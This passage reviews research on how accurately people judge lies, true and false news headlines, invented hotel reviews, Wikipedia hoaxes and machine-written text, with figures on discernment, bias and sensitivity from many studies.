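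Vrij and his co-authors replied in *A re-analysis that supports our main results* that their critics had also found a modest improvement. They said they had averaged two sets of results for statistical reasons, that this is not a confound in the statistical sense, and that whether the comparison groups were unusually inaccurate depends on the benchmark. Both sides agree that the method helps somewhat, but the combined figure can't show how well people do with it, which is what an interviewer needs to know.

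Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, pooled only the studies with human observers. Observers of interviews that used the cognitive approach were right 60 percent of the time on average, but only 55 percent after a correction for publication bias, with a confidence interval from 49 to 61 that includes chance. Observers who did not know what to listen for were right 52 percent of the time, while those told which cues to look for were right 76 percent of the time. The questions therefore seem to help little unless observers know which cues they are meant to bring out.

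The 76 percent figure is the strongest result for human judges in this literature, but it may be too high. Mac Giolla and Luke found signs of publication bias and large differences between studies, and they note that researchers have hardly tested what happens when senders know the method. A liar who knows that interviewers ask for the story backwards can rehearse it that way, and one who knows that judges count details can add some from another day. A suspect who expects the interviewer to hold back evidence can admit to being in the shop, but can only guess what the camera recorded. Interviewers can hold back evidence only if they have some independent of the suspect's account, and many people deciding whether to believe a stranger have none.

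## How well people judge news headlines

People are better at telling true news from false than at telling truths from lies, though how much better depends heavily on which headlines researchers show them. When judging news, they can draw on general knowledge, memories of earlier coverage and often an opinion of the outlet.

### What the pooled experiments found

Pfänder and Altay looked for experiments in which people rated the accuracy of both true and false items of real-world news. From experiments that tested a remedy, they used only the participants who had not received it. The 67 articles they found cover 2,167 news items and yield 303 separate estimates. The 194,438 participants came from 40 countries, but 34 percent lived in the United States, 54 percent in Europe and only about 8 percent in Asia or Africa.

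On a scale from 0 to 1, participants gave true news an average accuracy rating of 0.60 and false news 0.36. Perfect ratings would be 1 and 0, so their average error was 0.40 on true news and 0.36 on false news. Discernment, the standardized difference between ratings of true and false news, was large (d = 1.12, 95% CI 1.01 to 1.22) and positive in 298 of the 303 estimates. In every country, participants on average rated true news as more accurate than false news.

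The scepticism bias was much smaller (d = 0.32) and less consistent, with 203 of 303 estimates positive. These readers leaned slightly towards doubt, whereas people judging a stranger's words tend to believe them. The bias varied with study design. It was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale, about 0.22 in those with yes-or-no answers, and close to zero in those with a seven-point scale. It was 0.23 for plain headlines and 0.56 for headlines with a picture and an opening sentence, as on Facebook. Pfänder and Altay suggest that distrust of news on social media may explain part of the bias, but the studies being compared also differed in other ways.

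Pfänder and Altay had every individual rating for 42,074 participants. About 80 percent of them rated true news higher on average than false news, 8 percent rated the two equally, and 12 percent rated false news higher. The 80 percent only approximates the share of people with real skill, because someone who answers at random has a nearly even chance of rating true news higher, and a skilled reader can have bad luck. Still, it rules out the possibility that a few expert readers account for the whole average difference between ratings of true and false news.

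### From ratings to percent correct

The d of 1.12 does not measure how often readers are right, because most participants answered on a scale, and a rating of 2 out of 4 is neither right nor wrong. Suppose Ana rates every true headline 3 and every false headline 2. Ben rates two thirds of the true headlines 4 and the rest 1, and two thirds of the false headlines 1 and the rest 4. Both average 3 for true headlines and 2 for false ones, so their discernment is identical. But if a rating of 3 or more counts as "true", Ana classifies every headline correctly and Ben only two thirds.

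As with the d of 0.40 for lie detection, d is also harder to interpret because it depends on which standard deviation is used. Averaging each participant's answers makes the standard deviation smaller and d larger. If participants each judge ten true and ten false headlines, and call 60 percent of the true ones and 36 percent of the false ones accurate, they are right 62 percent of the time. But d is 0.5 when calculated from single answers and about 1.6 when calculated from each participant's averages.

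If 1.12 were a d' measured on single headlines, an unbiased reader would be right 71 percent of the time. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, reanalyzed the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments. The share of correct judgments was slightly lower, at 67.9 percent (68.5 percent for true headlines and 67.2 percent for false ones). These results correspond to a d' of about 0.9, nearly four times the average for detecting lies.

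Sultan and colleagues found no overall tendency to judge headlines "true" or "false", although participants in individual studies leaned strongly one way or the other. This variation, together with the differences between scales and formats, makes the scepticism bias a much less secure finding than discernment.

### Why headlines are easier than lies, and when they are not

False news often has features that can help readers recognize it. Pfänder and Altay cite studies that found it more politically slanted, surprising, disgusting and sensational than true news. These features attract readers at the expense of accuracy, and many readers seem to notice them. Outlets also differ in reliability, and the public's trust in them correlates strongly with fact-checkers' ratings in the United States and Europe. People judging whether a stranger is lying have no behavioral cues as useful as these.

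These features are more helpful in studies than they would be elsewhere, because researchers mostly take false items from fact-checking sites and true items from mainstream outlets. Anything that separates fact-checked rumors from professional journalism therefore also separates false from true. Results also depend on how difficult the selected items are. Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, reported that a representative sample of 3,025 Italians classified 70 percent of headlines correctly. In an earlier test, volunteers had judged each candidate headline correctly between 57 and 95 percent of the time. The researchers kept headlines in the range of 50 to 75 percent and revised the rest. The 70 percent therefore partly reflects these choices, and the study is more informative about differences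 between people and topics than about how well Italians judge the news.

Testing people on very few items can skew the results. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* (2026), participants recognized 79.2 percent of false items but only 47.2 percent of true ones. They saw only two false items and four true ones, so one unconvincing true story could account for much of the gap.

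In *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, Clemm von Hohenberg (2023) tried to choose items without relying on his own judgment. He collected 775,282 articles from Google News and 710 items from three fact-checking sites, then drew 40 at random from each, replacing those that were not political news or were otherwise unusable. Of the 80 items, 31 were false. Each of 1,393 Americans then rated eight items from 0 to 6. Politically moderate participants rated true items 0.86 points higher than false ones, which equals 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparable gap in Pfänder and Altay's collection was 0.24.

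Readers also do worse with new headlines that haven't been fact-checked, and lean towards believing them. Three papers in Pfänder and Altay's collection found this, including *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). Each day, Aslett and colleagues took the most popular new article from each of five groups of outlets, two mainstream and three low-quality. Participants judged the articles within 48 hours of publication. Six professional fact-checkers rated them separately, and their most common verdict counted as the correct answer.

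Many of the true articles in this design came from low-quality outlets, which accounted for 44 percent of judgments of true articles in the first experiment. A reader who trusted mainstream outlets and distrusted the rest would do very well in the standard experiment but often be wrong here. This probably explains part of the lower discernment, as does the absence of published corrections that readers might have seen.

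Images can also remove the telltale features. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (2025), participants who received no advice had a median d' of only 0.25 when telling real headlines from AI-generated visual misinformation, almost the same as the average for judging strangers' lies.

However, fresh headlines are not always hard to judge. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, sent 110 people three notifications a day for two weeks, each with a headline that a major outlet had just published. Some participants saw the original headline or a paraphrase, and others saw a version to which OpenAI's model GPT-4 had added false information. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated true headlines 3.61 on average and false ones 2.63. That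 gap equals about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, as in the pooled experiments. But GPT-4 invented the false details, which may have been more or less believable than what people who spread false news usually write.

### Sources and searches

Two large analyses disagree on whether showing a headline's source helps people judge it. Pfänder and Altay found that discernment was no better in studies that displayed the source (a difference of −0.22, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.03). Sultan and colleagues found that discrimination between true and false headlines was 0.44 higher when the source was displayed, on a scale where the average was 1.19, and that the difference was larger for Republicans than for Democrats. Both analyses compared studies that used different headlines, so neither isolates the effect of the source.

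An experiment can isolate the effect of a news source by showing the same article with and without the source named. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (*Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, 2023) did this with the most popular articles of the day. They also varied whether participants saw the full text or only the headline and opening sentence.

| Change in what participants saw | Effect |
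|---|---|
| Full text added, source hidden | 8.9 points more likely to match the fact-checkers |
| Full text added, source shown | 5.9 points more likely to match the fact-checkers |
| Low-quality source revealed, full text | 7 points less likely to call the article true |
| Low-quality source revealed, headline only | 6 points less likely to call the article true |
| Mainstream source revealed, full text | 4.3 points more likely to call the article true |
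| Mainstream source revealed, headline only | No significant effect |

People use the source sensibly, but it changes relatively few of their judgments. Participants who saw the full text with its source visited the article's web page, where the design and advertising may reveal more about an outlet than its name does. Aslett and colleagues suggest that this is why some earlier experiments, which showed only a publisher's name or logo, found that the source had no effect. Their full-text result also implies that headline-only experiments underestimate how well people judge articles they read.

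A reader's politics affects which sources seem credible. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that conservatives rated misinformation from conservative sources as more accurate than liberals did, and liberals did the same with liberal sources.

Searching online for more information about an article can make people more likely to believe false news. In their experiments, Aslett and colleagues encouraged a random half of participants to search before judging an article. About 30 percent of the others rated a false or misleading article true, and searching raised this share by 5.7 percentage points. It also raised belief in true articles by 7.2 points, so it mainly made people more inclined to believe whatever they were reading.

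In another of these experiments, people rated an article, searched online for information about it, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false, 17.6 percent switched to "true" after searching, while 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly rated it true switched to "false".

Search results recorded by a browser plug-in suggest why. When participants searched for the headline or address of a false article, 77 percent of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One false article described an "engineered famine". Searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable site 63 percent of the time, while searches that mentioned a famine without "engineered" never did. Belief in false articles rose among people who saw unreliable sites but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. However, people who search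 carefully may also judge articles carefully, so the search results may not explain the whole difference.

### Repetition

People find a statement more believable if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that people process familiar statements more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand reported in 2018 that prior exposure also makes fake news seem more accurate.

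Sultan and colleagues had data on familiarity from six studies with 2,619 participants. Familiarity increased people's tendency to judge headlines true by 1.03, more than any other influence they examined. It had no clear effect on people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones (0.16, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.30).

In the study of live headlines, run on people's phones, participants also gave higher ratings to stories they said they had heard before, by 1.08 points on the five-point scale. Those who were unsure whether they had heard a story rated it 0.51 points higher if it was true and about 0.87 points higher if it was false. Shevchenko and colleagues had created the false versions only moments earlier, so hardly anyone could have seen them. Participants who found one familiar were probably remembering the real story or something like it, so a false claim can seem more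 credible because it resembles the true report it distorts.

These results come from people's own reports, and someone may call a headline familiar because it sounds plausible. Experiments avoid this problem by controlling what people see first, though many of them use trivia statements. According to Sultan and colleagues, such experiments show that the effect can last for months and occurs even when people already know the right answer.

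Trusting familiar news is reasonable, since most news is true and important reports usually appear in several outlets. But it misleads people when a false claim is repeated often enough to become familiar.

### Political agreement

To test the effect of politics, researchers first ask a separate group which party each headline favors. They then compare how supporters of each party rate headlines that favor their own party and headlines that favor the other party. Pfänder and Altay found 14 papers with such comparisons, covering 31 samples. Discernment was nearly the same for both kinds of headline (a difference of 0.08, not statistically significant). But the scepticism bias was −0.20 for headlines that favored the rater's own party and 0.58 for those that favored the other party, a difference of 0.78.

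Participants could tell true from false equally well for friendly and unfriendly headlines, but they demanded more before believing an unfriendly one. Their apparent lean towards believing friendly headlines (−0.20) could be due to chance. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news they dislike, not too gullible about news they like. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* (2023) describes studies from countries including Scotland and Turkey in which people also dismissed news that conflicted with their politics.

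But that conclusion depends on which point on the answer scale counts as neutral. The bias varied with the scale and disappeared on seven-point scales, so a different scale could make the same participants look gullible about friendly news. The difference of 0.78 between friendly and unfriendly headlines is more reliable than either figure alone.

Whether one party's supporters judge news better than the other's depends on the headlines. Sultan and colleagues found that Republicans were worse at telling true news from false (a difference of −0.42 in discrimination). Clemm von Hohenberg found that extreme liberals rated true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, while extreme conservatives rated them only 0.6 points higher. But the false items in his sample more often suited conservatives, and the difference tended to disappear when he balanced the items.

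Clemm von Hohenberg also reanalyzed a widely cited experiment with 24 headlines, in which Democrats had done better than Republicans. He drew 16 of the headlines at random 500 times, each time keeping the balance between true and false and between the parties. Democrats did significantly better in only 49.2 percent of these smaller sets. The original researchers could easily have chosen headlines that showed no significant difference.

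In the Italian survey, people on the right also did somewhat worse, but distrust of scientists predicted low scores more strongly. Together, the topic and all the traits that Bertolotti and colleagues measured explained only 13 percent of the differences in scores. Participants were correct 73 percent of the time on the war in Ukraine, 70 percent on climate change and 67 percent on vaccination.

### Attention and time

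Reading too fast may keep people from using skills they have. Shevchenko and colleagues tested this by giving participants only seven seconds to read some headlines but unlimited time to answer. The limit barely changed ratings of true headlines but raised ratings of false headlines by 0.22 points. The gap between the two shrank by about a quarter, from about 1.1 points to 0.8.

Readers probably need time to notice what is wrong with a false headline, while a true headline has no error to find. Earlier experiments that Shevchenko and colleagues cite support this explanation. Under time pressure, people got worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but their general leaning towards answering "true" or "false" did not change. When other researchers let people revise a hurried answer, the participants became less likely to believe false headlines.

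Seven seconds is long enough to read a headline, so the experiment shows that even a mild time limit affects judgment. It may still underestimate the effect of ordinary scrolling, because participants knew they would be asked about accuracy. Reminders to think about accuracy, one proposed remedy for false news, depend on the difference between noticing a headline and judging it.

### Careless thinking or motivated reasoning

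Pennycook and Rand argue that people fall for false news mainly because they don't stop to think. Others argue that people reason about news to protect their political loyalties, and that good thinkers are better at finding reasons to believe what suits them. Both accounts allow that people sometimes believe false news that favors their side, but they differ on the effect of thinking ability. If carelessness is the problem, good thinkers should be better at telling true news from false, whichever side it favors. If loyalty drives the reasoning, good thinkers should favor their own side's news more than other people do.

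Researchers usually measure thinking ability with the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

Sultan and colleagues estimated the effects of thinking ability, politics and other factors in a single model, in which average discrimination was 1.19. They estimated the effect of familiarity separately.

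| Factor | Change in discrimination | Change in leaning towards "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher analytic thinking | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Greater age | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | 0.07 (may be zero) | 0.10 |
| Republican instead of Democrat | −0.42 | 0.12 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | 0.10 (may be zero) | 0.29 |
| Stronger effect of politics on analytic thinkers | 0.04 (may be zero) | 0.16 |
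| Familiar headline | 0.16 (may be zero) | 1.03 |

Analytic thinking had the largest effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones, and it helped supporters of both parties, as Pennycook and Rand would expect. But it also went with a wider gap between how people judged headlines that favored their party and headlines that didn't, as the political-loyalty account would expect. The two accounts mostly concern different aspects of judgment, since thinking ability is related mainly to how well people tell true from false, and political loyalty to how much evidence they demand before believing a headline.

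The evidence for carelessness is stronger because it includes experiments with time limits, which show cause and effect, as correlations with test scores cannot. Sultan and colleagues advise treating the extra partisanship of good thinkers with caution because the effect is small, and they note that earlier studies with large, representative samples failed to find it.

People's tendency to believe news that suits their politics may have little to do with wanting to protect their party. They see more of this news, so it may be more familiar to them. And someone who already believes, on what they consider good grounds, that a politician is dishonest has a reason to expect a new scandal about that politician to be true.

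It is also unclear what the cognitive reflection test measures. People who score well on it may make more effort, know more about the news, or better remember which sources are reliable. Open-minded thinkers are also not always better at telling true news from false. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (2025), students who scored high on open-minded thinking rated both true and false news as less reliable than other students did.

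Education had no clear effect on discrimination, though better-educated people were slightly more inclined to call headlines true. In Italy, education also made no significant difference after researchers accounted for other traits. Older people did better than younger ones in the American data, although they share more false news. Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who join online studies are probably more skilled with computers than others their age. Participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had 0.60 higher discrimination than those from the survey company Lucid, a difference nearly as large as the effect of analytic thinking.

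*Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (2026) found that participants' judgments of headlines tended to be more accurate when they felt surer of them. However, participants who were more confident in general, as measured on an unrelated task, were worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

### What happens when nobody asks

Every experiment described here asks people whether a headline is accurate. Pfänder and Altay point out that this question makes people think about accuracy, so they may be less discerning, and perhaps less sceptical, while scrolling. Sharing a headline is also a different decision from believing it. In the study of live headlines, participants were willing to share 11 percent of true headlines and 7 percent of false ones, a modest difference given how much less they believed the false ones.

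Pfänder and Altay note that most people see little false news online, and suggest that they may be safe mainly because they rely on reputable sources and avoid unreliable ones. Rating tasks don't measure this protection, because they show everyone the same false headlines. Someone who judges headlines badly but reads only a careful newspaper may end up with fewer false beliefs than a skilled judge who spends hours on rumor sites.

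Clemm von Hohenberg simulated people seeing mostly news that suited their politics. Liberals became slightly worse at telling true from false. Among the most liberal, the gap between their ratings of true and false items fell from 1.13 to 1.05 points. But liberals saw only about 14 false items on average, compared with 25 for conservatives, because most of the false items suited conservatives.

The share of headlines that are false matters for the same reason as the share of lies in conversation. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 headlines a person reads are false, and the person judges them as well as Sultan and colleagues' average participant. That person will believe about 16 false headlines and doubt about 300 true ones. Pfänder and Altay therefore argue that rejecting true news may do more damage to people's beliefs than accepting false news. But the number of errors doesn't measure harm, because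 believing one false claim about a medicine can harm a reader far more than doubting a true report about a minor election.

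## How well people judge fake reviews, hoaxes and machine-written text

People can often judge a headline by the outlet's reputation or what they already know about the story, but they have little besides the text to judge a stranger's hotel review or an encyclopedia article on an obscure subject. People who try to detect strangers' lies from transcripts do only slightly better than guessing, and early experiments with online writing had similar results.

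### Invented hotel reviews

For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid 400 American workers on Mechanical Turk one dollar each to write a fake review of one of 20 Chicago hotels. Each worker was told to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department and to write a realistic, favorable review as if they had been a guest. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, matched in length. Three students then each judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

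| | Genuine reviews judged correctly | Invented reviews judged correctly | All reviews judged correctly | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 87.5% | 36.3% | 61.9% | 0.80 |
| Student 2 | 95.0% | 18.8% | 56.9% | 0.76 |
| Student 3 | 70.0% | 36.3% | 53.1% | 0.17 |

All three students had a truth bias. Student 2 told real reviews from invented ones about as well as student 1, but called fewer than 12 percent of the reviews invented and so scored five points lower. Only student 1's score was clearly better than chance. The students agreed with one another barely more than chance would produce, so they were probably not relying on the same signs. When the researchers told judges in advance how many reviews were invented, the truth bias shrank, but accuracy stayed about the same.

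The sample of judges is tiny, but a later test with unfavorable reviews gave a similar result. According to *Deception detection in text* (2021), people judged 61 percent of those reviews correctly, compared with 57 percent of the favorable ones.

The invented reviews did differ from the genuine ones. Genuine reviewers wrote more about the hotel itself, with words such as "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location". The people who made up reviews wrote more about the circumstances of the trip ("husband", "business", "vacation") and used more superlatives and positive words. They also used "I" and "my" more often, although earlier research had found that liars refer to themselves less. Ott and colleagues suggest they did this to make the stay seem real.

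Ott and colleagues did not report which cues the students used. They suspect the cues were unreliable, and cite a study of online dating profiles in which judges relied on features unrelated to deception, such as the use of "you".

### Two groups of writers

The genuine and invented reviews in the hotel experiment differ in who wrote them as well as in whether they are true, a flaw that affects both the cues and the accuracy figures. The genuine reviews came from people who had posted on TripAdvisor before, because the researchers had removed 1,607 reviews by first-time reviewers as more likely to be fake. The invented reviews came from paid crowd workers.

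If regular TripAdvisor users tended to mention bathrooms and floor numbers, and crowd workers left them out even when describing a hotel they had stayed in, the word "bathroom" would separate the two sets of reviews without being a sign of honesty. Asking the same people to write one honest and one invented review would remove this problem, because each writer's habits would appear in both. The later set of unfavorable reviews did not solve it, because the genuine reviews came from six travel sites and the invented ones again came from Mechanical Turk.

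Nobody checked that the TripAdvisor reviewers had stayed at the hotels. The researchers reduced the risk of counting fake reviews as genuine by choosing popular hotels, which have less to gain from buying praise.

The flaw could make people look better or worse at spotting fakes than they are. Differences in style unrelated to lying may have helped the judges. A professional writer of fake reviews may also be harder to catch than a crowd worker paid a dollar. The problem extends beyond one experiment, since Loconte and colleagues found that 120 of 289 reports on automated lie detection in text used fake reviews.

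### Wikipedia hoaxes

A Wikipedia article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo stayed online for almost seven years. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) tested how well people spot such hoaxes. They selected 64 that had survived for at least a month and attracted at least five views a day. They matched these with 64 real articles that were similar in length, links and formatting and had been created on the same days. Crowd workers saw a hoax and a real article side by side and tried to pick the hoax without searching the web. Ten people judged each of 320 pairs, and 66 percent of their choices were right.

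Choosing between two articles is easier than judging one, because people can compare them and a general tendency to believe doesn't lower their accuracy. Under the signal detection model, 66 percent accuracy on pairs implies a sensitivity (d') of about 0.58. An unbiased judge with that d' would be right about 61 percent of the time on single articles, close to the accuracy of the best judge of hotel reviews. The hoaxes tested were also unusually good, since they had survived their first day and only 8 percent of Wikipedia hoaxes do.

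The researchers worked out which cues raters used by comparing the articles raters suspected with the actual hoaxes. Raters tended to suspect short articles with little formatting and few links to other Wikipedia pages. In these pairs, however, the hoaxes tended to be longer than the real articles. The hardest hoaxes to spot were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest.

Raters also considered the content. Nearly everyone recognized "Burger King Stunners" as a hoax, but 69 percent of judgments on an article about DXMM, a real Philippine radio station, were wrong. That article was short and clumsily worded.

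Suspecting an article with few links is more sensible than the experiment suggests. Across Wikipedia, successful hoaxes had fewer links per 100 words than legitimate articles, but Kumar and colleagues removed most of that difference in the experiment by matching the articles. Length is a less reliable sign. Successful hoaxes in their data had a median of 134 words, compared with 71 for legitimate articles. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) examined a different sample and found that most hoaxes were about as long as other new articles or slightly shorter. It also found that hoaxes had fewer links to outside websites.

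The most useful signs were outside the text. A quarter of the successful hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with about 3 percent of legitimate articles. Raters saw only the articles, but a program that could use this information picked the hoax in 86 percent of the pairs.

### Who wrote a text and whether it is true

Language models have added another question for readers, whether a person wrote the text at all. Suppose a town council votes to close a library. Four articles about it might be:

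| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a person** | A reporter describes the vote | A resident invents a bribe |
| **Written by a machine** | A chatbot summarizes the minutes accurately | A chatbot invents a bribe on request |

A reader who always recognizes machine-written text might reject all of it and believe everything written by people. Given 100 true and 100 false articles from each source, this reader would correctly believe the 100 true articles by people and reject the 100 false ones by machines. But the reader would also believe the 100 false articles by people and reject the 100 true ones by machines. The reader would be right about authorship every time but right about truth only half the time, no better than guessing. Someone who had attended a council meeting might know which articles about it were true and have no idea who wrote them.

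Recognizing machine text helps a reader judge truth only if machine text is false more often than human text, and even then, a reader who rejects all of it may make more mistakes than one who believes everything. Suppose machines write 200 of 1,000 articles and 60 of those are false, while people write the other 800 and 40 of those are false. A reader who rejects all machine text and believes the rest catches 60 of the 100 false articles but also rejects 140 true ones. That reader judges 820 articles correctly, compared with 900 for a reader who believes everything.

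### Machine-written news

Loth and colleagues asked people both questions about short news texts, each on its own scale from 0 to 100. They report 2,318 judgments by 1,054 participants, mostly European and university-educated. Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote the machine texts.

Participants gave machine and human texts almost the same authorship ratings, with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations that chance could easily explain. No model was easier to recognize than the others, although some were small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Legitimacy ratings also overlapped almost completely. The study gives no percentage of correct answers for either question.

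About 98 percent of the texts came from machines, so the comparison between human and machine texts is less precise than one would expect from the number of judgments. If the judgments were divided in the same way, only about 46 concerned human texts, and the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Its best-supported result is therefore that the six models seemed equally human.

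Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Loth and colleagues attribute the decline to mental fatigue, but this shift in response bias could also come from boredom or growing suspicion. Three quarters of participants judged 22 texts or fewer, so the decline was observed only in the minority who continued. The paper also states that 1,054 people each judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than it reports.

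In a smaller companion paper, *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report that long sessions weaken judgments of truth, while judgments of authorship stay fairly stable. They also report that GPT-4's texts seemed far more human than other models' texts. This difference did not appear in the larger study and was probably an accident of the smaller sample.

### Whether machine-written falsehoods are more convincing

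People might believe a machine's falsehoods more than a person's, even if they can't tell which is which, because the machine may write more clearly. Spitale and colleagues tested this with tweets written by GPT-3 and by people. Respondents scored 0.89 out of 1 at recognizing GPT-3's false tweets as false and 0.92 for those written by people. The difference was larger for true tweets, which respondents recognized as true more often when GPT-3 had written them (0.84 against 0.72).

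Readers made slightly more mistakes when the model wrote the false tweets, about 3 more per 100, but they recognized accurate information more easily when the same model wrote it. Loth and colleagues found no overall difference in how legitimate human and machine texts seemed, and they cite an earlier study in which readers found political messages by a GPT model as credible as those by journalists. Machine-written falsehoods seem to be at least about as believable as human ones. But these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they cannot show whether the more fluent models of 2026 have a larger advantage.

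Readers may also judge the same text differently once they know its author. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a study in which readers struggled to tell AI-written stories from human ones and often preferred the AI versions until they learned who had written them. Knowing the author can affect whether readers believe a claim as well as how much they like a story.

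### Mistaken rules about authorship

Most studies find that people are poor at recognizing machine-written text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Consumers correctly classified 53.2 percent of restaurant reviews as human or machine-written, readers of medical school applications 56 percent of personal statements, and trainee teachers 49.9 percent of school essays. Only two of 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50 percent.

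That count makes people look somewhat worse than they are, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of raters and ignored how many texts each one judged. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy program were 97 and 99 percent accurate, but under this method, even a perfect score from only two raters would not count as clearly better than chance.

People judge machine-written text badly partly because they rely on the wrong cues. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or a language model had written online self-descriptions. Participants were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, according to Dibia (2026) in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author. A model can easily produce all of these, and the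 researchers showed that it could use them to write self-descriptions that seemed more human than ones written by people.

Outside experiments, readers sometimes call a text machine-written when they mean it is bad. Dibia analyzed 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 35.1 percent of the reviews of books about generative AI, but in no more than 5.7 percent in any other category. Some used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing. Others cited specific evidence, such as passages that looked like pasted chatbot answers or an author who did not seem to exist. A missing author is better evidence than a dull style, but nobody knows which of the books machines wrote, so the reviews can't show how often readers were right.

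### Readers who use chatbots often

Some readers recognize machine-written text very well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge whole nonfiction articles of up to 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*. A model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, so topic could not help people tell them apart. The judges received no training or feedback.

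Four of the researchers' first five judges rarely or never used chatbots for writing, and they called 57 percent of the machine articles and 52 percent of the human articles machine-written. The fifth edited chatbot text every day and made almost no mistakes, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar experience. On average, these five experienced judges recognized 93 percent of the machine articles and misjudged about 4 percent of the human ones. These figures correspond to a d' of about 0.1 for the inexperienced judges and more than 3 for the experienced ones.

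The researchers chose the fifth judge for an exceptional score, which could have been luck. They chose the other four for their experience with chatbots, and all four also did well, which is much better evidence that this experience matters.

The experienced judges then assessed four more sets of 60 articles, which included texts by a different company's model, paraphrased texts and texts that a model had rewritten to seem human. Across all five sets, the majority verdict of the five judges was wrong for only one of the 300 articles.

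| What judges noticed | Inexperienced judges | Experienced judges |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Took any unusual or "fancy" word as a sign of a machine | Looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Grammar | Took correct sentences as a sign of a person | Knew that people make more mistakes |
| Tone and structure | Took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine | Looked for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings |

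Using chatbots seems to teach people far more about spotting machine-written text than short training does. Dibia cites a study in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3's texts only to about 55 percent. Someone who edits machine text every day sees thousands of examples that they know a machine wrote.

This skill matters most when few texts are machine-written. If 100 of 1,000 articles were machine-written, the average experienced judge would flag 129, 93 of them (72 percent) correctly. The average inexperienced judge would flag 522, 11 percent of them correctly. Accusations can damage a writer's reputation. In 2026, people accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, but the charge failed.

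Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, and the skill can fail suddenly. One experienced judge recognized 93 percent of the paraphrased articles but only 17 percent of those by o1-pro, a newer model from OpenAI, and none of the ones rewritten to seem human. The judge had relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. This failure did not show in the group's vote because the other four judges still did well.

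### Models released in 2026

Russell and colleagues' experiments used models from 2024, and there seems to be no comparable test of experienced readers with models released in 2026. Some of the old signs are disappearing. *StoryScope* (2026) notes that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer long dashes than earlier models. It also cites research in which automated detectors recognized 97 percent of models' creative writing as machine-written, but only 3 percent after the models were trained to imitate human style. Readers who learned the habits of 2024 models may therefore miss many newer texts.

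*StoryScope* compared human and machine stories written from the same 10,272 prompts and found that the models' narrative choices were more alike than people's. These differences were still clear after the researchers edited the stories for style.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the newest models can recognize machine writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 percent of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human authors. The models' explanations mostly cited features that earlier research had linked to machine writing.

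Machine text in 2026 therefore still differs from human text, and people who read enough of it may learn to notice some of the differences. But models can detect patterns too faint for people to see, so their success doesn't show that experienced readers still reach 93 percent. The models did worse when a person had supplied the ideas and a machine had written or polished the prose. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in a smaller test, recognized 81 percent of these texts as machine prose, compared with 96.5 percent of fully machine-written ones. Many people now write this way, and their texts can't simply be classed as human or machine-written.

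## Confidence and accuracy

People who are bad at spotting deception can limit the damage if they know when they are likely to be wrong. A manager who is right about 54 percent of her employees' excuses could act only on the judgments she feels sure of. This helps if those judgments are right more often than the rest, which depends on her calibration, or how closely her confidence matches her accuracy. If she is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the judgments she feels 90 percent sure of are right.

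### Three questions about confidence

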